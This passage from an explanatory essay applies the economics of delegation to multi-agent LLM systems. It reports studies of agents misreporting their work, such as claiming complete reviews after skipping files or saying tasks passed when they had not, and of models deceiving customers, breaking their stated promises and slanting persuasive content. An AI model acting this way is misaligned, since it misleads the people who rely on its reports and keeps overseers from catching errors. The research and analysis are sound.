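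Subordinates' honesty also depends somewhat on what the superior asks for. When the chance of conflict was 40%, subordinates answered honestly in 16% of conflicts if they could only state facts about the situation, compared with 2.5% if they could only recommend a project. At a 60% chance of conflict, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Brandts and Cooper found a much larger effect from letting people write freely. In their game, a superior oversees two subordinates who need to choose the same action, numbered 1 to 5. One wants a high number and the other a low one. The best action for the group changes from round to round, and only the subordinates know it. The theory predicts that if the superior decides, she will learn nothing from them and always choose 3, which gives the subordinates an average total of 70.4 points. If she knew the best action,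 they would get 80.

When subordinates could only send a number, they often lied, and the group did no better than if the superior had always chosen 3. When all three could chat freely, the subordinates almost never lied, and the group achieved about half of the possible gain. Delegating with free chat didn't achieve this gain, because the subordinates tended to settle on 3 themselves. The same people played together repeatedly, so they had reputations to protect, but this was also true of the groups that could send only numbers.

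Brandts and Cooper then added several features of chat to the numerical messages. These features reduced lying less than half as much as real chat did, and they didn't improve the group's results. Brandts and Cooper can't fully explain why free writing makes people so honest. Their experiment suggests that theories based on bare messages may underestimate what a superior can learn from ordinary conversation, though it doesn't directly test Dessein's comparison, because delegation also left two subordinates to coordinate with each other.

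### Procurement officers in Punjab

Field experiments on formal authority are difficult because an organization has to let researchers change who decides. Best, Bandiera and colleagues ran one with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. They studied 600 officers in 26 districts who buy supplies for the government. They shifted authority from the monitors who approve purchases to some officers, and also offered some officers financial incentives.

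Greater autonomy alone reduced the prices the government paid by 9% without reducing quality. It also led officers to spend more time on procurement, as the theory of initiative predicts. But autonomy lowered prices only where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect on prices overall, though it lowered them where the monitor didn't delay approvals.

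Both results make sense if an officer needs a reason to look for a good price and the freedom to act on it. A bonus does little when a monitor delays approving the purchase. When the monitor approves purchases promptly, the officer already has some freedom, so more autonomy adds little, but a bonus can motivate him to use the freedom he has.

The monitors did harm by delaying, not by finding projects they liked better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior loses profit when she delays an urgent project, but a monitor who doesn't pay the higher price may have no reason to hurry. The experiment also bears on Dessein and Holden's argument for removing a layer of management, because the government gained by taking authority away from intermediaries who used it badly.

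The experiment changed formal authority, but it reveals less about who had real authority beforehand. Monitors who approved purchases promptly may have been rubber-stamping them, which would explain why transferring the formal right changed little. Or they may have checked purchases carefully and prevented as much waste as they caused. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing, in addition to prices, how often monitors changed or rejected what officers proposed, and what they knew when they approved the rest.

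### How to measure real authority

Aghion and Tirole recognized that real authority is hard to measure and suggested several ways to do it. Researchers can look at features of an organization that should affect real authority, such as how many people each superior oversees, how many layers of supervision there are, and how concentrated ownership is. They can also give people questionnaires, examine whom past decisions benefited, count how often superiors overrule subordinates, or find out whom people in the organization lobby. If colleagues lobby the project engineers before a decision and the outcome suits the engineers, the engineers probably have real authority, even if someone else has the formal right to decide.

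A researcher who uses the number of subordinates to measure real authority can't use the same data to test whether busy superiors lose control, because using that measure means assuming that they do.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) used a 2006 survey of manufacturing firms to construct an index of plant managers' autonomy in each country. Dessein and Holden report that the index correlates strongly (0.8 in absolute value) with Hofstede's measure of attitudes towards hierarchy, which draws on answers from IBM staff in the 1970s. They take this as a sign that culture affects delegation. The attitudes data are about thirty years older than the survey, so plant managers' autonomy in 2006 can't have caused those answers. But countries differ in many lasting ways, such as wealth and law, that could affect both attitudes and delegation.

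A plant manager could also score high on autonomy either because the manager has a formal right to invest or because superiors always approve the manager's proposals. The country averages are therefore some evidence of how much control local managers have, but they can't show whether that control is formal.

Counts of overruled proposals miss the ones that subordinates hold back, as Aghion and Tirole warn. The card game shows that the count can also be low because subordinates rarely have anything to propose. In the version with low congruence on both sides, when the superior keeps the decision, the average efforts imply that she overrules an informed subordinate in only about 9% of rounds. Subordinates get their own favourite in only about 5%, less than half of what the theory predicts, and in the other 86% they have learned nothing and have no project to propose. To judge how much freedom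 subordinates have, one therefore needs to count both overruled and successful proposals, and to have some idea of what the superior knew when she approved the successful ones.

Court records are another source of evidence. When a subsidiary pollutes a river, for example, a court may have to decide whether the parent company really controlled it. Aghion and Tirole cite a growing view among legal specialists that directors, parent companies and creditors should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities or subsidiaries, since they are then more likely to have real control. Such cases could give researchers detailed accounts of who knew what and who decided. But the cases come from organizations where something went wrong, and the parties have a strong interest in disputing how much control they had.

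## What reports from language models convey

Delegation beats a report in Dessein's model because a biased subordinate who knows x will disclose only a range that contains it. People in laboratory experiments often disclose more than that, and so do language models, at least when they know the answer and only have to state a number.

### Eight models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the subordinate in the uniform example. Each model received x to six decimal places, its bias b and both parties' payoffs, then sent the superior one short message with no explanation. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. Each model advised on the same 200 values of x under each prompt, at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

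The first four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The study later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. With some further tests, the total was 39,569 calls. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages conveyed by dividing the scale into 20 equal parts and calculating how much a message revealed about which part contained x. A score of 1 means the message identified the part, and 0 means it revealed nothing.

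| Bias, b | Models' score | Score in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, but the decline was much smaller than the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.12, they conveyed about four and a half times as much information as the equilibrium allows.

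The models usually reported the true value x plus the bias b, rather than a range or x itself. If x was 0.40 and b was 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". With no bias, every model reported x exactly, and with a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the figures were within 0.002 of x + b. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty.

In theory, this code can't last, because a subordinate who expects the superior to subtract b should add more than b. The models didn't add more than b. Each message was a single call with no reply, so they never saw a superior correct their figures.

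### Able to play the equilibrium, but not inclined to

In a further test, the prompt told each model how many ranges the equilibrium has. The reasoning models could then often work out the ranges themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four older models almost never did.

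A model could pass this test by applying a memorized formula to whatever number it was given. To check for this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave models a false hint, in which the number of ranges was two more than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint in 9% to 35% of its messages and stated a range from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2%, so only Gemini showed much sign of checking whether the number was possible.

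Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly missed the reasoning models' ability because of an error in their analysis. Their software took the first number in each message and estimated x as a linear function of it. This works for plain figures, which the models sent without the hint. After the hint, some messages read "Interval 7", which the software treated as the number 7. Others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the software used only the 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium ranges correctly to six decimals in 80% of its messages, yet the software scored it 0.170 and found only two ranges.

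The corrected software reads a range as its midpoint, a plain figure as before, and a label such as "Interval 7" as the average x of the other messages with that label. With this correction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. The error didn't affect the percentages of correct ranges above, which come from searching the text of the messages. It didn't affect the main result either, because the messages without the hint were plain figures. But an orchestrator that extracts one number from every subagent's report by a fixed rule could misread reports in the same way.

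The study doesn't show whether these models would be honest if vague reports left them better off. The superior was a statistical procedure that learned which values of x led to each message. With such a superior, a model that states x + b loses b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12, while one that reports the equilibrium ranges loses 0.0496. The hint left the models worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

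### Subtracting a known bias

The following calculation extends Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study, which doesn't compare reports with delegation. Suppose a subordinate always reports x + b and the superior knows b. She subtracts b, learns x and builds the right plant, so her loss is zero. If she delegates, he builds x + b and she loses b². The report is therefore better than delegation, which reverses Dessein's ranking, and its advantage grows with the bias.

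The models came close to this pattern. When the superior corrects for the average offset, the subordinate's loss exceeds the superior's by about b², so subtracting b² from the models' median losses gives an estimate of the superior's loss.

| Bias, b | Superior's loss with an equilibrium report | With a report as the models wrote it | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
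| 0.04 | 0.0132 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0011 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 | 0.0144 |

At a bias of 0.12, her loss from the report is about an eighth of her loss from delegation, whereas her loss from an equilibrium report would be more than twice her loss from delegation.

In practice, she may not know the bias exactly. Let m be its average and s² its variance, and suppose the subordinate adds the same bias to his report as he would to his decision. She subtracts m from every figure, which leaves only the variation around the average:

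Loss with a report = s²

Loss with delegation = m² + s²

For example, suppose the manager's bias averages $10 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. In the units used for the pump company, the chief executive loses 9 if she asks for a report and corrects for the average bias, and 109 if she delegates. If she takes every figure at face value, she builds the plant he would have built and loses the same 109. A report of this kind is therefore never worse than delegation, and it is better if she makes a reasonable correction.

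She can estimate the correction from earlier cases in which she eventually learned x. If the bias varies independently from case to case, using an average over n cases adds s²/n to her loss, so a report is still better when s²/n is less than m². With the figures above, one earlier case is enough, since her loss would be 18. If the manager's average bias were only $1 million, she would need more than nine cases, but she would then gain little from the correction.

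The result depends on reports being at least as consistent as decisions. Suppose the manager would always build a plant $10 million too large, but the amount he adds in his reports has a standard deviation of $12 million. Her expected loss is then 144 if she asks for a report and 100 if she delegates, so she should delegate.

### Models trained to win

A model that has practised the game against a superior who adjusts may not keep to a constant offset. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a sender that learns by reinforcement, repeating messages that have brought good results. The sender is a simple learning algorithm, not a language model, and the superior always knows its current code and responds as well as she can.

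Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased sender never settles on one of the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's theory. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses the same message for all the highest values of x. Below a certain point, it reveals x almost fully but keeps inflating its messages. For a given value in this range, it learns to use the message for a slightly higher one, the superior adjusts, and the sender inflates again. Eventually the sender rarely uses the lowest message, so the superior treats that message as uninformative, and the sender starts using it for middling values.

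Both parties still do better than in the best equilibrium. This improvement alone doesn't overturn Dessein's ranking, since with b = 0.1 the superior's loss would have to fall from 0.0308 to below 0.0100. She also can't correct reports by subtracting a fixed amount, because a figure that meant 0.40 last month may mean 0.35 now. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that messages would convey less if she learned the code more slowly than the sender changed it. This seems likely when a developer updates a model and the orchestrator still uses an old correction.

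Some experiments have trained language models directly to influence an audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to audiences not used in training. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to compete for audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media, and found that small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. Neither experiment used the plant-size game, but both suggest that training can change how a model reports without anyone asking it to lie.

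Training doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose employer preferred not to give customers what they were owed. The experimenters first checked that the model knew the right answer. In one case, the agent invented a rule about opened packages to deny a customer a refund to her card, though the records showed she was entitled to it. Under the business incentive alone, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several lines of business. Further training for honesty reduced the lying, and training for the company's interests didn't measurably increase it.

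Readers can't correct these lies by subtracting a known bias, because a statement like "You are not entitled to a refund" contains no quantity to adjust. A customer who knows that the agent wrongly denies one valid claim in five can be more suspicious of a denial, but she can't tell whether her own claim was wrongly denied.

A model's accuracy about facts is also weak evidence that it will do what it has announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models instructed to maximize their own outcome in games broke their public announcements in 57% of scenarios on average. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't trust a subagent's promise to run the tests as much as it trusts a figure the subagent has measured.

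### Facts left out

A subordinate can also mislead by leaving things out, and this can make delegation the better choice again. Suppose that in one case out of ten the manager knows something, such as a competitor's plans, that makes the best plant $40 million smaller, and he leaves it out of his report. The report is otherwise exact once the chief executive subtracts his bias. She knows how often he omits something but not when, so her best option is to build every plant $4 million smaller than the corrected report implies. Her average loss is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 40², or 144. If he made the decision himself and took the fact into account, her loss would be only 100, the square of his $10 million bias.

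In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) measured two kinds of dishonesty, false reporting and omission, in a simulated trading firm staffed entirely by instances of Llama-3.3-70B. Two traders received private signals about the market, chose whether to share them with each other, and told a manager what positions they held. When the manager divided capital between them based on these reports, they misreported their positions in only 4 of 1,200 decisions (0.3%) and withheld useful signals from each other in about 4% of decisions. Omission was more common than false reporting, but both were rare, and a single model in one simulated firm can't show how common either is elsewhere.

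Models omit much more when they are given a reason to slant what they say. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and gave the others short, flat descriptions with caveats, so a reader could check every fact about a sponsored book and still not learn what was good about the others. Invented claims were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, while superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. Without the instruction to persuade, the models described both kinds of book in nearly the same way.

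### Reporting work that wasn't done

In all these examples, the subordinate knows the relevant facts. A subagent, however, may report on work it hasn't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a large set of files. One was to examine 221 files of code and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Another was to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The files always fitted within the amount of text the leading models could handle at once, and the researchers asked the agents in the prompt to explain how they had scoped their review.

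Smyth and colleagues compared each agent's final response with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the response was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

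The researchers had also planted serious defects in the files, such as an alarm for fraud whose response was switched off.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Missed files and didn't say so | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

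Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. At most 47% of claims to have read every file were true, because only 366 runs had read every file and another 409 falsely claimed they had.

These rates come from five demanding tasks that the researchers designed partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so they aren't estimates for ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a more natural sample in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

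Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. More than two-thirds overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had done some of it. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. But it had sent the result to the wrong branch, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) that it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Another agent reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check was for the old version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

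Summaries can also lose information, even when the agent writing them doesn't claim to have completed any work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through systems in which some agents search for documents and pass summaries to others. When an agent summarized one document at a time, between 1% and 15% of its output contained mistakes, depending on the system. In one system where an agent summarized everything a search had returned, the rate was 62%.

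### Why this is a different loss

An agent that claims to have read 221 files after reading 150 has made a precise but false report, unlike the true but vague reports that cheap talk produces in equilibrium. Reports in Dessein's model also get vaguer as the conflict of interest grows, but nobody gave these agents a reason to want a different result from the one the user wanted.

Language models may still have another kind of bias. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, because graders couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. If so, the agent is biased towards appearing to have finished, and a superior can respond by doubting every claim of completeness. This would make her less confident in the report, but it wouldn't tell her what was in the files the agent hadn't read.

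Errors in language models' reports can be optimistic or pessimistic, so no fixed correction would work for both. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents spend days translating large programs. Worker agents sometimes reported that they had finished when tests still failed, that they were stuck when they could have continued, or that a task was impossible when another approach existed.

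Another difference is that the superior can often check these claims. The number of files an agent has opened is hard information if the system keeps a log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records of the work. The detector found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for them.

### Why delegation doesn't cure it

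Suppose the agent reviewing the payments service has skipped the file with the bug that lets customers into each other's accounts. Customers are equally exposed whether the agent recommends the release to an orchestrator, which approves it, or has the right to decide and releases the service itself.

The same is true in the plant example. If the manager hasn't studied part of the market, his estimate of x contains an error, whose average square is v. This error adds v to the chief executive's loss whether she builds from his estimate or lets him do so, as in Argenziano and colleagues' model when the subordinate had run only a few trials. If his bias b is constant and she can subtract it from his report, her total loss is v with a report and v + b² with delegation. Delegation lets her benefit from information that the subordinate has and wouldn't disclose, but not from information that he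 never gathered.

This also applies to defects that an agent has seen but failed to recognize. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in some reviews it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The model had apparently read the argument it expected instead of the one on the page. Delegating the decision to the model would have given it no better grounds for rejecting the proof.

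Adding agents gets more of the work done but does not make models more candid about what they leave undone. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70% and reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reviews still fell from 46% of runs to about 31%.

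This experiment changed who read the files but didn't change who had the right to decide, so it doesn't show whether a subagent would read more files if it knew its decision would be final. People in Fehr and colleagues' card game worked harder when they had authority. If subagents did the same, delegation could reduce the work left undone for Aghion and Tirole's reason, even though Dessein's reason wouldn't apply.

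## Whether subagents should decide or only report

In an agent system, formal authority is the permission to take an action without approval, such as merging code into the shared version, sending a message to a customer or deleting a table from a database. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace this permission from the user down through the company that deploys the system, the orchestrator and the subagents to the tools. They argue that the system should authorize each action separately, because an agent with a valid credential may still lack permission to use it for a particular action.

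A subagent has real authority when the orchestrator accepts its summary without checking it. Suppose only the orchestrator can merge code, but it merges whatever a subagent recommends because it hasn't read the files. The subagent then decides what goes into the product, even though the logs list every merge as the orchestrator's.

Agents can also gain real authority without knowing more than the others. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents, all running the same model, that had three hours to build a civilization in Minecraft. Nobody appointed a leader, but the agents began to ask Ada for approvals, apparently because Ada was the first agent in their directory, and Ada wrote the colony's plan. This was a single run of a game, but it fits poorly with Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which real authority comes from information.

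### One task under both arrangements

The subagent in the earlier example has read forty files of database code to find out why a program is slow. Suppose the program is an online shop whose order page takes four seconds to load because it looks up each item's price separately. The subagent could rewrite the lookup, which would take a long time, or add a cache, a temporary copy of the prices that the page can read quickly and the shop refreshes every ten minutes. It tries the cache, and the page loads in 0.6 seconds.

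If the subagent can only report, it recommends the cache and gives the loading time and the test results. The orchestrator can reproduce both, so they are hard information. The subagent's judgement that a rewrite would take too long is soft. The orchestrator can accept it or read the forty files itself, which repeats the subagent's work and fills the orchestrator's *context*, the text that a model can take into account at once. If the orchestrator accepts the judgement, the shop gets the same cache as if the subagent had merged the change itself.

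Suppose a second subagent is adding flash sales, in which prices change at a set minute. Only the orchestrator knows about both tasks. If the first subagent reports that prices may be ten minutes old, the orchestrator can see that the shop would display the wrong prices during a sale and ask for the rewrite instead. If both subagents can merge their own work, each change passes its own tests, but the shop displays the wrong prices.

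Keeping the decision helps the orchestrator only if the report mentions the delay. If the subagent wrote only that the page now loads in 0.6 seconds and all tests pass, the report would be true, but the orchestrator would make the same mistake.

Delegation fails here because each subagent lacks information about the other's work, as in Alonso and colleagues' model of divisions whose decisions must fit together. Neither subagent is biased.

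### Reading and writing

Yan (2025) argues mainly from conflicts of this kind in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. Giving both subagents the full history of the task would reduce such misunderstandings, but the bird and the background might still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions" and therefore recommends a single agent that works through the task in order.

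A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* made the case for using several agents. In Anthropic's system, an orchestrator sends subagents to search in parallel, then combines their findings into an answer. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as ordinary chats. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, regardless of which agent makes the decisions.

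The positions in the two posts are closer than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents only searched and reported, and Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit at the time because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel. Yan noted that the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually answered questions and wrote no code.

Anthropic also found that orchestrators can give subagents search instructions that are too vague. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Another of Anthropic's recommendations is that subagents save long results as files and send the orchestrator only a reference. This reduces the information lost in a chain of summaries without giving subagents any more authority.

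Cognition has since revised its position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that systems of several agents now work in practice if only one agent at a time makes changes and the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". For example, a separate agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best if it starts without Devin's context. Devin, which has the user's instructions, then decides which findings to act on.

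Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger tasks. According to Yan, these managers tend to give overly detailed instructions, which backfires when they don't know the code well. This is a reason for an uninformed superior to leave more to her subordinates. But this is a company's account of its own product, and Yan gives no measured comparison with subagents that make changes in parallel.

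Cursor, another company that makes coding tools, has gone further in letting subagents act. It first used a central agent to control quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but reported in January 2026 that this agent created more bottlenecks than it solved and that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Lin (2026), *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a later Cursor system in which planners divide up the work without writing code, and workers write the code without planning. When Cursor had this system rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, using the model Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, whereas Cursor had to pause the older system before its second hour. The two systems differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much the division of authority contributed. Planners could also still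 make conflicting decisions, since two that were unaware of each other could design the same thing differently.

In the largest of these examples, subagents wrote almost everything. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent divided the problem into parts and assigned them to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and submitted its proofs to the shared version, where an automatic grader checked them.

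Because the grader could verify each proof, the lead could let the helpers choose how to prove a statement without having to take their word that the proof was correct. Whether a proof was correct was hard information, so Dessein's reason for delegating did not apply. Yan similarly argues that other showpiece projects, such as building a web browser with many agents, have a simple criterion of success that a computer can check, and that most real software doesn't. In the online shop, a test can measure how fast the page loads, but someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable for prices to be ten minutes old.

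### Overload

An orchestrator with many subagents resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. Even if the lead in Martin's example had spent all its time reviewing the helpers' work, it would have had about 1.7 minutes per helper.

Its context also fills up. In Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, an orchestrator repeatedly chooses which of seven subagents to call next. Zhu and colleagues measure its uncertainty about this choice by its *entropy*, which is zero if it is sure whom to call and 2.8 bits if all seven seem equally suitable. In their model, the entropy after t steps is:

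H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes swings in uncertainty that die away as the orchestrator solves the task. The second grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, as the subagents' outputs pile up in the orchestrator's context. The number β measures how badly this accumulation affects a particular model, and H₀ is a constant. Zhu and colleagues fitted the equation to orchestrators working on 679 tasks, with a limit of 20 steps. They found that models which reason at length do well on isolated tasks but often fail as orchestrators, because their context becomes too crowded.

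Cursor responds to this problem by separating planners from workers. This keeps the details of the code out of the planner's context, but the planner is then less able to judge what the workers propose, so the workers gain real authority, as a busy manager's subordinates do.

### Permission scopes

An agent's *permission scope* is the set of files, tools and actions it may use, and it works much like a delegation set. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may "edit proposals but not budgets". Permission can also be conditional, for example expiring after ten seconds or applying only inside the company's network. When an agent passes part of its task to another agent, the scope can only get narrower. Liang's minister similarly limits what a senior official may decide or pass on to a junior.

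In the online shop, the orchestrator could let the subagent change anything in the database folder but nothing in the payment code. Like the cap on the size of the plant, this lets the subagent use its information while ruling out the changes that are riskiest for the orchestrator.

However, a good scope is harder to work out than a good cap. The chief executive can calculate the best cap because plant sizes lie on a scale and she knows the manager's bias, but files have no such order. The harmful cache is inside the permitted folder, while the best repair might require changing the order page, which is outside it. A subagent that can't make the best repair may settle for a worse one within its scope, just as the manager builds at the cap when the market needs a larger plant.

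### Effort and overruling

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating carries over less easily to subagents. They argue that people work less when they expect their superior to overrule them. A subagent usually starts with an empty context, so it has no record of how often orchestrators ignored earlier subagents' work. It may make the same effort whether or not it has the final say.

If so, the orchestrator doesn't need to give up the right to decide. In the earlier worked example, if the subordinate had worked just as hard without that right, the superior would have got about 0.563 by keeping it, compared with 0.500 by delegating.

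Models might still have learned the human pattern from text written by people. An experimenter could test this by telling some subagents that their choice will be final and others that an orchestrator will review it, then counting how many files each group opens.

Delegation to a subagent is also usually revocable. The orchestrator can undo a merge because the system keeps earlier versions of the code, but it can't recall a message sent to ten thousand customers. A developer can make delegation binding by not giving the orchestrator permission to undo a subagent's merges, which is easier than it is for a chief executive to bind herself.

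Dessein's model gives a reason for binding delegation only if the subagent would distort its reports when the orchestrator can correct its choices. The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study mostly just added their bias to the true figure, so a superior who knew the bias could correct for it. With such a subagent, the orchestrator would gain little from binding delegation and could not remove the cache once it noticed the flash sales. The case for binding delegation could become stronger if training taught subagents to exaggerate.

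### Errors and conflicts of interest

The economic models assume that the subordinate wants something different from the superior, but many failures in agent systems have other causes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records from seven systems and groups them into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment here doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had different goals, since agents can also misunderstand each other.

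When a disagreement comes from error, combining both parties' knowledge can be better than letting either decide alone. Suppose the orchestrator and a subagent each estimate how many servers the shop needs. Both estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent. The average squared error is 4 for the subagent's estimate and 12 for the orchestrator's.

| How they decide | Average squared error |
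|---|---|
| The orchestrator uses only its own estimate | 12 |
| The subagent decides | 4 |
| The orchestrator averages the two estimates equally | 4 |
| The orchestrator gives the subagent's estimate three times the weight of its own | 3 |

A report is better than delegation here, but only if the orchestrator can roughly estimate how much more accurate the subagent is. The orchestrator also needs its own evidence, because two instances of the same model that have read the same misleading document will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it.

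Conflicts of interest do arise when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped the agents share a budget. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. A leader may therefore be useful when the agents' users want different things, but some of these failures came from agents that hadn't read what the others wanted.

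### Comparing architectures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game and software engineering. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total computation the same across 260 configurations, so each agent had less computation when a system had more agents.

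| Architecture | How the agents work | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | The baseline for the percentages below |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system collects their outputs | Errors amplified 17.2 times; 70% worse on planning |
| Decentralized | Agents communicate directly with each other | 9.2% better on web browsing |
| Centralized | Subagents work through an orchestrator | Errors amplified 4.4 times; 80.8% better on financial analysis |
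| Hybrid | Subagents have an orchestrator and also communicate directly | Worse than a single agent on planning |

The task mattered more than the number of agents. An orchestrator helped a great deal in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. In planning, where each step depends on the ones before it, every arrangement with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already solved more than 45% of the tasks.

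Kim and colleagues used these patterns to predict performance. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 supports having an orchestrator check subagents' work before combining it. It doesn't show that the orchestrator also needs the right to decide, because the orchestrators in the centralized systems both checked and decided, while nobody checked in the independent systems. To separate the effects of checking and deciding, an experiment would need a third arrangement in which an orchestrator comments on each subagent's work but the subagent makes the final choice, much as Devin decides what to do with its reviewer's findings.

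Letting agents choose their own work is different from letting them commit it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined requests and responses, but struggle when they have to work as peers with no clear hierarchy. In one of its experiments (summarized in Chinese in 冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, 2026), 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while separate agents with fixed assignments found 21 using about 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. Within the same parts, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, and only 12 flaws were found by both. Freedom to choose mainly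 changed where the agents looked. Another agent judged whether each finding was new and real, so even the coordinating agents didn't have the final say.

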